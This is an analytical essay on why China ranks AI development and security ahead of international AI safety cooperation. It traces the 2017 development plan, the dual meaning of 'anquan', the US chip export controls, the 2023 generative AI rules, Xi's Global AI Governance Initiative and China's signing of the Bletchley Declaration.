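# Why China puts AI innovation and national defence ahead of international AI safety cooperation

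## How China makes AI policy, and what it means by safety

China is the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence (AI), and its government has treated the technology as a matter of national strategy since 2017. It funds research, pushes companies to use AI in industry, and decides which chatbots may reach the public. It also takes part in international efforts to prevent serious harm from AI. Chinese representatives have signed declarations at AI safety summits, and President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and announced the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. But Chinese officials and scholars also argue that falling behind in AI is itself a danger, that Western safety agendas can serve to hold China back, and that China must not cooperate with Washington on American terms.

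China might reject safety cooperation (joint work between states on the risks of AI) altogether, reject it only on American terms, or endorse it in words while accepting no limits. If it rejected cooperation altogether, it would stay away from talks even when it could help set the agenda. If it objected only to American terms, it would join bodies it had helped to design, but resist cooperation that was tied to controls on chip exports. If its support was only verbal, it would sign only agreements that imposed no obligations on it. China could both object to American terms and be reluctant to accept any limits, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart from outside.

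Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 gives some support to both. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asked countries to keep AI always under human control and, immediately afterwards, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change of posture in the speech but doubted whether action would follow. China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build their products.

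### Who decides

The Communist Party directs the ministries that write China's AI rules. Its leading body, the Politburo, holds study sessions where members hear from an expert and then from Xi. AI is the only frontier technology it has studied twice in this way, according to UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, a Taiwanese news report. At the first session, in October 2018, Xi described faster AI development as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. The theme of the April 2025 session was "development and regulation", as Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* noted, but Xi again wanted effort concentrated on advanced chips and basic software.

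Below the Politburo, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues the big development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the AI Plus initiative of 2025. Ministries and agencies produce nearly all the regulations. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, mapped these bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. The table draws on his account, and on Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* for the military.

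| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the binding rules on algorithms and chatbots; runs model registration and testing before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads AI Plus |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is heading; funds major projects |
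| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry; sets technical standards |
| Foreign Ministry | Leads AI diplomacy, with its arms control department as coordinator |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs foreign intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces; its equipment and science bodies link defence work to civilian technology |

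The CAC is unusual in being both the office of a Party commission on cyberspace and a state regulator. It therefore answers to both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, as Asia Society explains. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs the commission.

The agency leading AI policy has changed as the leadership's concerns have changed. The science ministry was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, a period that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the "Go-Go Era". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the lead when the state wanted control over online content. After ChatGPT appeared, Sheehan writes, the top leadership was alarmed by the gap with the United States and reconsidered the balance between control and development. It then apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy. The government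 has not made that role public, and Sheehan says that parts of his account are informed speculation.

He observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them. The usual channel also does not reach the armed forces. China's delegation to the 2024 AI talks with Washington came from five civilian agencies and the Party's foreign affairs commission, with no military body listed. An assurance from Chinese diplomats about military AI therefore does not by itself bind the armed forces.

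### Who advises

Several of the best-known advisers have ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan is an important outside adviser to the State Council, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Fu Ying was a vice minister of foreign affairs. The Carnegie Endowment describes all three as policy entrepreneurs whose standing rose with CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yao Xu, who runs the daily business of a centre on global AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, prepared *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) with colleagues for a forum at the conference where Xi spoke.

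State think tanks are closer to the bureaucracy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for instance, belongs to the industry ministry and helps to test models and draft standards. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation devoted to AI safety, has no such official status. Early in 2025 its newsletter for foreign readers, AI Safety in China, highlighted a long analysis of AI safety and national security by a think tank with ties to the security apparatus.

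The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the terms and requirements in China's main AI regulations back to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. Scholars can therefore supply the content of a rule, but that falls far short of deciding what the Party wants the rule for.

### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which usually means freedom from accidents, and "security", which means protection against enemies. In Chinese politics it also covers the security of the Party's rule. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection against a model that escapes its operators' control, foreign hackers, banned opinions, or all of these.

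Alex Colville thinks foreigners hear too much of the first. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he examined standards that the CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to test their models for 31 risks, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that is refreshed every month. Some of the risks would be familiar anywhere, but violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two offered none and praised the government's work in preserving culture. The third named some, along with government-sponsored ones. He also found that 10 of the 17 companies behind a much-praised safety pledge of December 2024 had contributed to the standards.

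Sheehan agrees that the CAC spent most of the past five years on political content. He argues that over roughly the last two it has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents, and its standards committee, TC260, has added loss of human control to its list of risks. The two accounts are compatible, since Colville describes what a company must do to get a chatbot approved and Sheehan describes what regulators have begun to add. Nothing in either suggests that the CAC will drop political control to make room for the newer concerns. The practical problem for an American negotiator is that both sides could agree to cooperate on AI *anquan* but mean different risks by it.

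The word "controllable", which often follows *anquan* in official phrases, is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought Xi's use of "loss of control" in July 2026 was more significant because it was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but she could not say whether he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do.

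Official English translations can obscure the balance that Chinese policy sets between development and safety. In the official English of Xi's 2026 Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, one sentence begins, "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese is 中国始终坚持发展和安全并重, literally "China has always upheld equal weight for development and *anquan*." The English keeps the emphasis on safety but drops the equal weight given to development, which the Chinese names first. TC260's earlier *AI Safety Governance Framework* is more literal in English, with "equal emphasis on development and security" followed directly by a principle of giving priority to innovation.

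Smaller translation choices in the speech also matter. Xi asked how *anquan* could survive once algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text has "How to ensure security", while the newsletter Sinocism, in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Both translations are defensible, but the official one suggests states and threats, while Sinocism's suggests machines that go wrong.

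### Coordinating development and security

The phrase about equal weight is part of a wider Party principle, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which requires officials to pursue growth and security together and use each to support the other. The fullest explanation is in a manual that the Party sent to its committees across China in early 2022. The propaganda department and the office of the National Security Commission wrote the manual, which compares development and security to two wings in flight or the two wheels of a cart.

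The principle began as a correction to earlier policy. For decades, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Party judged local officials largely by economic growth and trusted that wealth would solve its other problems. Xi came to power convinced that growth had brought its own dangers, including corruption and foreign influence. Tariffs and export controls then made the outside world look hostile too. The Party still expected development to strengthen security, but it now also expected security policy to protect development.

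The two halves overlap in technology. The manual describes foreign "strangleholds" on supply chains as the Achilles' heel of the Chinese economy, and innovation as a matter of survival. By this reasoning, a country that cannot make its own advanced chips already has a security problem, before any AI system causes harm. A Western safety researcher might count slower AI development as a gain in safety, but it counts as a loss of *anquan* if it leaves China dependent on foreign technology. Much of the Chinese case against foreign safety proposals starts from this concern about dependence.

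The principle permits strict regulation as readily as a rush for growth, and Chinese leaders have used it for both, so it should not be read as a fixed formula for policy. The Center's editors also could not tell whether the manual's security arguments were the true reasons for the policies or a way to get a reluctant bureaucracy to support them. Economic policy must still follow the principle under the Central Committee's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, which Li and Wu cite in *Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*.

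### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean a meeting or a treaty, and the price differs enormously.

Talks require the least of a state of any form of cooperation. It gives up officials' time and may have to reveal a little about what it fears. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue in which they would "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from both. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using its new name for AI of any kind.

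Incident alerts are harder for a government to give, because it has to admit that something has gone wrong. The September agreement included a channel for them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the plausible example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Warning a rival about such an event would also reveal what the model could do. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

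US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging practices reveals less than joint testing, because a government can describe its methods without sharing its results. Joint tests of a model would expose its abilities and weak points, including any that an intelligence service hoped to exploit.

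Binding limits reduce freedom of action. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a limit, but it was only spoken and comes with no inspections or penalties. To make it binding, each military would have to give up some speed in battle and let the other verify its compliance. Sheehan thinks bargains of the form "we do X because you've promised to do it too" are unlikely for now, and expects the important measures to be domestic ones on each side. If he is right, China's refusal of a binding limit would be weak evidence about China in particular, and would have to be compared with what Washington was prepared to accept.

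### Which sources carry weight

In December 2016, The Guardian reported that Chinese state media had said China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a commercial tabloid. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses this case to introduce a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the authority of a comment depends on the rank of whoever issues it.

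Party decisions and leaders' speeches therefore come first. The Washington think tank CSIS calls the report to the Party Congress, held every five years, arguably the most authoritative document. Texts at this level show the direction officials must follow, but seldom what anyone will do in the short term. The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 moved AI safety up the Party's agenda, but China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that commentators found few specifics in it. How to read a speech also depends on its audience. Before July 2026, Xi made his most substantial remarks on AI in Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries, whereas in Shanghai he was also seeking support from foreign governments.

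Ministry statements rank next. They are good evidence of a ministry's position within its own field and of what Beijing wants on record, but their omissions are harder to interpret. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips, which had been among the most closely watched issues beforehand. This omission shows that China chose not to publicise the subject, but it doesn't establish whether the two leaders discussed it.

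A signed article by an official carries the authority of the author's post, but it may also be an attempt to influence a debate inside the government. One of Xi's most important state security officials wrote the essay translated in Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security*, partly to signal that the era of putting growth above everything else had ended. The essay is strong evidence of what the security apparatus wanted other officials to believe, but it doesn't show whether the economic ministries agreed.

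Scholars' essays rank lower still. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), which Yao Xu of Fudan wrote for the state magazine Beijing Review, shows which arguments a well-connected academic could make in public and thought worth making to foreigners. Scholars often contribute ideas to regulation, so such an essay may anticipate a policy, but only a later official text can confirm that it did.

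State-media commentary is usually the weakest evidence, except for People's Daily editorials, which carry the authority of the Party's Central Committee. Global Times commentary does not. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early commentary of this kind reveals the bounds of acceptable debate and domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow. A single article can also contain statements of differing authority. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, taken from Xinhua, the official news agency. That call has the authority of a leader's words, while the article's remarks by Wu Xinbo, a Fudan professor, represent only his own views.

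## 2017 to 2022: the plan to catch up, and the first chip controls

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made AI a national priority and set a goal of leading the world in it by 2030. Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a major step towards global leadership in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). Ministries and local governments had to turn the plan's goals into projects and budgets.

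DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan gives two main reasons for hurrying. Developed countries already treated AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and China's economy needed a new source of growth. The plan also acknowledged China's weaknesses. The country ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI, but it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

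| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | In step with the most advanced countries | Some technologies and applications lead the world | China leads the world and is its main centre of AI innovation |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
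| Law, ethics and safety | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | First system of laws, norms and policies; ability to assess and control *anquan* risks | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The 2025 target for the core industry was worth about $59 billion at the time, as Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. To meet all three targets, the core industry had to grow by about 20% a year for a decade.

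China's target dates soon became well known abroad. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented them as a forecast, warning that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) opens with his remark.

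### What the plan required on law and safety

The timetable puts safety behind industry. The State Council wanted Chinese AI companies in the top international tier by 2020, but gave itself until 2025 to develop the ability to assess and control the risks. Its 2030 goals include no separate milestone for safety. Even the passage on law concerns rules "that promote the development of AI", and the drafters wanted safety rules for driverless cars and service robots so that companies could put these machines to use quickly. That order looks more reckless now than it was in 2017, when the most successful AI systems recognised faces and speech and nobody had yet built a chatbot like ChatGPT.

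The safeguards were fairly demanding on paper. Regulators would hold accountable both the designers of a system and the people who put it to use, and would monitor algorithms from design to results. They would judge systems by their complexity, risk and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system acts as it does), and build a platform for testing and certifying them. The drafters' most immediate worry was jobs. They also promised to work with other countries on common problems, including "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines turning against their makers' purposes.

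By the end of 2025 China had binding rules for algorithms and chatbots but no general AI law. The plan's legal target was the "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations", so whether China met it depends on how one reads "initial".

The plan's security aims were partly political. The drafters valued AI because it could detect changes in the mood of groups and so help keep society stable. They also wanted the armed forces to draw on civilian AI.

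Chinese planners expected foreigners to help China become the world leader in AI. Chinese companies would buy firms and open research centres abroad, foreign companies would set up laboratories in China, and everyone would share open-source code. China had long wanted to make its own chips, and its industrial policy set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency by 2025. In the meantime, its AI developers could buy American chips.

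### The catch-up argument

Behind the plan was an argument that Chinese officials and scholars have repeated, in whole or in part, ever since:

1. China fell behind in earlier technological revolutions, and its weakness exposed it to foreign coercion.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, so a country that lags in AI will lag in industry, government and war.
3. A state outside the first rank has to accept rules that others write and supplies that others can cut off.
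4. Therefore China can be secure only if it develops AI fast enough to stay in the first rank.

A familiar saying in China, "the backward get beaten" (落后就要挨打), usually brings to mind the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century. A commentator for the Hong Kong news site HK01 applied this history to AI in *AI是帶來棄民問題還是普遍有錢有閒？*, arguing that the gap between East and West was small before the first technological revolution and widened quickly after it. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, writes in *China's AI Strategy* that AI will disrupt the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

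Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies gives the fullest account of why a lag would be hard to reverse. In *人工智能：一项战略性技术的应用及治理*, written after ChatGPT appeared, he argues that great powers must always stay in the leading group. The leader in AI uses its technical advantage to capture markets, and the revenue pays for its next advance. Military demand adds investment. As this cycle repeats, it becomes harder for latecomers to catch up. A commentator on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, extends the concern in the Party manual about foreign "strangleholds" to advanced models, computing power and technical standards, and concludes that China needs its own technology.

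The argument also has a slogan, 不发展才是最大的不安全, or "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, applied a version of it to AI on 30 March 2023. Elon Musk and a group of AI experts had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zhou replied that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", as quoted in Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop'* (2023).

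He may not have coined the phrase, and the idea is certainly older. In May 2014 Xi, talking about poverty and regional conflict, told an Asian security summit in Shanghai that development was the greatest security for most Asian countries. The slogan therefore looks like a general Party doctrine that people later applied to AI, rather than a conclusion drawn from studying what AI might do.

It has since become accepted enough to appear in the headline of Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist Gong Ke, alongside the words "AI development must be unified with *anquan*". Gong argues that society cannot demand absolute safety and stand still, but he wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs and to monitor models for as long as they are in use. Zhou, by contrast, had used much the same words to justify putting off concerns about risk.

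### Does it justify less safety work?

The argument depends mostly on the claim about rules and supplies. Countries have suffered from falling behind in technology, but they have also profited from technology they did not invent. Germany and the United States overtook British industry partly with machines that the British had developed first. If AI resembles steam power, China could do well by quickly adopting other countries' inventions, as long as it could buy them. But sellers might refuse, which makes leading in AI, and not just using it widely, a matter of security.

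Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about how capable China's AI must become, not how carefully Chinese laboratories should test their models along the way. To conclude that they should do less safety work, one must also assume either that the dangers are still far off or that safety work slows development too much.

Zhou wrote on the social media platform Weibo that it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks of AI*). Xu Zhijun, rotating chairman of Huawei, made a similar case in September 2026. NOWnews' *放緩AI恐慌？* quotes him as saying that Chinese developers could not yet perceive the risks at the frontier and should speed up until they could. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would gain from the acceleration. The argument also weakens as China advances, because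 the risks get closer, and a laboratory that waits until it perceives a danger will start on its safeguards late. Yet Xu also named the security of AI agents as one of Huawei's priorities.

Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, has accepted the catch-up argument while also working on safety. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. The Carnegie Endowment treats the paper as an early example of a concern that began to surface among China's elite scientists around 2020, in the middle of the drive to catch up. In December 2026 he said that development came first and that fear alone should not restrict it. But he also favoured restricting systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design, according to a Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы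 Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Researchers who study loss of control worry most about such systems.

Official wording supports Gao here. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that innovation was the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", as translated in David Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. A baseline should hold however fast development goes. But Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) observed that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and technological independence. Officials could address all of these concerns and still do little about accidents.

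The objection about speed is stronger. Party doctrine holds that development and security support each other, but Rebecca Arcesati points out in a commentary published with *Chinese Assessments of AI* that they also compete in Chinese debates. They compete for researchers and for computing power, since a chip that is testing one model cannot train the next. The fewer chips a country has, the larger the share of its computing power each test takes up.

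### The October 2022 export controls

The United States first restricted sales to individual Chinese companies. In April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which had to stop its main operations within weeks. In 2019 it began restricting sales to Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended controls to the whole country to limit its supply of advanced chips.

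Under the new rule, companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that combined very fast calculation with very fast links to other chips. Developers need both to train a large model, because they spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule also applied to many chips made with American technology in factories outside the United States, including factories in Taiwan. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, exceeded the rule's limits, and about a month later Nvidia introduced a version for China with slower links.

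To limit China's ability to make such chips itself, the department also restricted sales of American tools to Chinese factories that produced advanced chips, and barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without permission. China could not easily replace what it lost. Estimates from 2024 put its self-sufficiency in chips at about 30%, well short of its target of 70% by 2025.

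American officials justified the rule mainly on military grounds, but also cited human rights. They argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, the date set in the 2017 plan. The Commerce Department did not justify the rule as protection against AI accidents or loss of control.

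Chinese officials saw the chip controls as an attempt to contain China. The day after the controls were announced, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological dominance, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Lu describes American policy on Chinese AI as blockade, sanctions and punishment, and thinks the chip limits were meant to stop China from training AI models.

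Good evidence supports the Chinese reading. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies. But the United States also had a real military reason. A chip that can train a chatbot can also serve a weapons laboratory, so the department could not have blocked only the military use. Lu himself calls AI a dual-use technology and explains how commercial progress improves military systems, which is close to the American case for the controls. The motive may have mattered less to planners in Beijing than the effect, which was the same in either case.

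The October 2022 controls strengthened the argument that China had to catch up. When people warned in 2017 that foreigners might cut off China's supplies, they had no example to cite, and later they had only ZTE and Huawei. Now they could cite a rule that applied to every AI developer in the country.

Brazil and India were also behind the leaders in AI, but their companies could still buy the A100, so the chip controls don't show that lagging is enough to get a country cut off. Washington blocked sales to China because it saw a military rival, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 was part of what alarmed American officials. Catching up may therefore protect China in the long run but provoke the restrictions it fears in the meantime. American talk of a race can likewise provoke the competition Americans fear. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls such talk a self-fulfilling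 prophecy, since Chinese leaders hear it too and may come to believe that whoever falls behind will stay behind.

### Why American safety proposals became suspect

A limit on training large models would tend to preserve the ranking of countries at the time they agreed to it, and the United States was ahead. Governments would probably have to track chips, measure computing power and inspect data centres to enforce such a limit, and the same measures would help Washington enforce its export controls. After October 2022, Chinese officials had an obvious reason to wonder whether an American safety proposal was meant to make AI safer or to keep China behind.

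Chinese scholars soon made this point about rules in general. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) argued that the United States and Europe used "soft rules", the non-binding norms then under discussion for military AI, to build up their own advantage. Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, went further in 2025. She had long wondered why warnings about human survival failed to unite countries, and concluded that defining AI risk had become a form of international competition. By September 2026 the suspicion had reached ministerial level. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*, Chen wrote that "certain countries" used national security to justify trade blacklists, technology controls and a monopoly on standards.

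The suspicion fits some proposals much better than others. The pause that Musk and others asked for in March 2023 applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. By Zhou's own estimate, Chinese companies were two years away from that level, so they could have kept working while the leading American companies paused. But if the chip controls stayed in place, a permanent ceiling on computing power would make China give up its chance of closing the gap without getting any chips in return.

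## 2023 and 2024: rules for chatbots, a global initiative and the Geneva talks

In early 2023 Chinese companies had barely begun to release chatbots, and the government had to decide how strictly to regulate them. On 11 April the internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code. In July the CAC and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the first binding regulation in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. The final version was much easier on developers than the draft.

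### From the April draft to the July rules

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the final text in English. The main changes were these:

| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
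| Research | Covers research and development as well as public services | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
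| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before release | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
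| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | None of its own; authorities may suspend the service |

Sun and Zeng explain in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the draft made companies responsible for meeting its standards on data and accuracy, whereas the final rules require only an effort. Developers train chatbots on enormous quantities of internet text, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the original standard "effectively impossible". Some of the softening therefore corrected a rule that no company could have obeyed, and would have made sense even in a country that put safety first.

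The dropped fines had a maximum of only about $14,500, and companies still face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity and personal data.

The decision to exempt research favoured development. The draft would have allowed the CAC to regulate a laboratory's work from the start, but under the final rules its authority begins when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Until then, a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without the CAC's approval. Sun and Zeng point out that China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were not limited to services offered to the public.

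### Who wanted the changes

Chinese scholars held round tables on the draft, published specific amendments and got much of what they wanted. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Wang Liming, a prominent law professor, argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. Zhang Linghan, another leading scholar, titled her analysis with the slogan that Zhou Hongyi had used against a pause.

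The weak economy helped them. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The Carnegie Endowment sees a recurring pattern in which Chinese leaders relax control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. ChatGPT had just made them feel weak, so if the pattern holds, we can't infer from the July rules what Beijing would do if it were in the lead.

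### What stayed strict

The government gave up very little control over political content. Chatbots must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce anything that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. The company is legally the producer of whatever its chatbot writes, which Zou and Zhang describe as a first for AI services in China. Inspectors can demand explanations of the company's training data and algorithms. The final text also added two provisions to the draft. Users as well as companies must now respect socialist values, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

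The CAC's pre-release tests are also demanding in practice. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that a model must answer at least 90% of questions on sensitive subjects acceptably. Some companies waited months for permission, and others abandoned chatbots for industrial uses of AI. But eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect.

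The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks foreigners have paid too much attention to the restrictions. Her paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and serve partly to help the industry, by giving it information and coordinating its efforts. The changes on profiling and addiction support her argument, because both removed a safeguard for users and gave companies more freedom. But her argument does not explain the content controls, which took up the industry's time and money. The government seems to have put political control first, the growth of the industry second and the protection of users third.

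This testing had little to do with catastrophic risk. The CAC wanted to know what a chatbot would tell the public, while researchers who worry about loss of control want to know what a model can do, including inside the laboratory that built it. The research exemption left testing inside the laboratory to the developers.

China's best models were far behind when the rules took effect, but its companies largely caught up over the next year and a half. Sheehan attributes this to talent, capital and computing power, not to regulation. Still, the experience makes it harder to argue that a country will fall behind in AI if it requires tests before release. It provides little evidence about how a limit on training would affect a country's progress, because China never imposed one.

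### An equal right to develop AI

On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before, though Chinese officials must have drafted most of the Initiative earlier. It sets out principles in eleven points, and its Chinese text commits no government to a specific action.

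Its central claim is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China therefore opposes forming exclusive groups or drawing ideological lines that obstruct other countries' progress in AI. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers to development and cut the global AI supply chain. The document does not name the United States, but the second objection describes the US chip controls as Beijing sees them.

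Other points deal with safety more directly. China asks for testing and evaluation based on levels of risk, with stricter treatment for riskier uses of AI. It also asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, keep them under human control at all times, and build them so others can audit them and trace their decisions. The document does not specify the risk levels, who would run the tests, or what should happen to a system that fails.

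China also wants the United Nations to have a larger role, but its wording is cautious, supporting only discussion of an international body within the UN framework to coordinate questions of development, *anquan* and governance. In June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had gone further by backing an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A body that only coordinates could give developing countries a voice without inspecting Chinese or American data centres.

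The reasoning behind the Initiative is clearer in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, a report that the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published in the same month. Lu Chuanying and colleagues (2023) argue that developed countries see control over the rules as a way to keep their industrial lead. They accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise rule-making, and cite Britain's coming AI safety summit as an example. Britain spoke of a common approach to risk, they write, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had let slip his real aim, joint leadership with the United States in future technologies. They add that most developing countries could only accept standards that others had written.

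The complaint about representation is fair, since few developing countries had much say in AI rules in 2023. But the report also urges China to compete for the leading role in writing international rules, which is close to what it accuses the West of doing. The report still proposes separate dialogues with Washington and London on AI safety and stability, to look for common ground and prevent misjudgements.

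### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. His delegation promoted the new Initiative, asked for more representation for developing countries and repeated the principle that development and *anquan* should have equal weight, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union.

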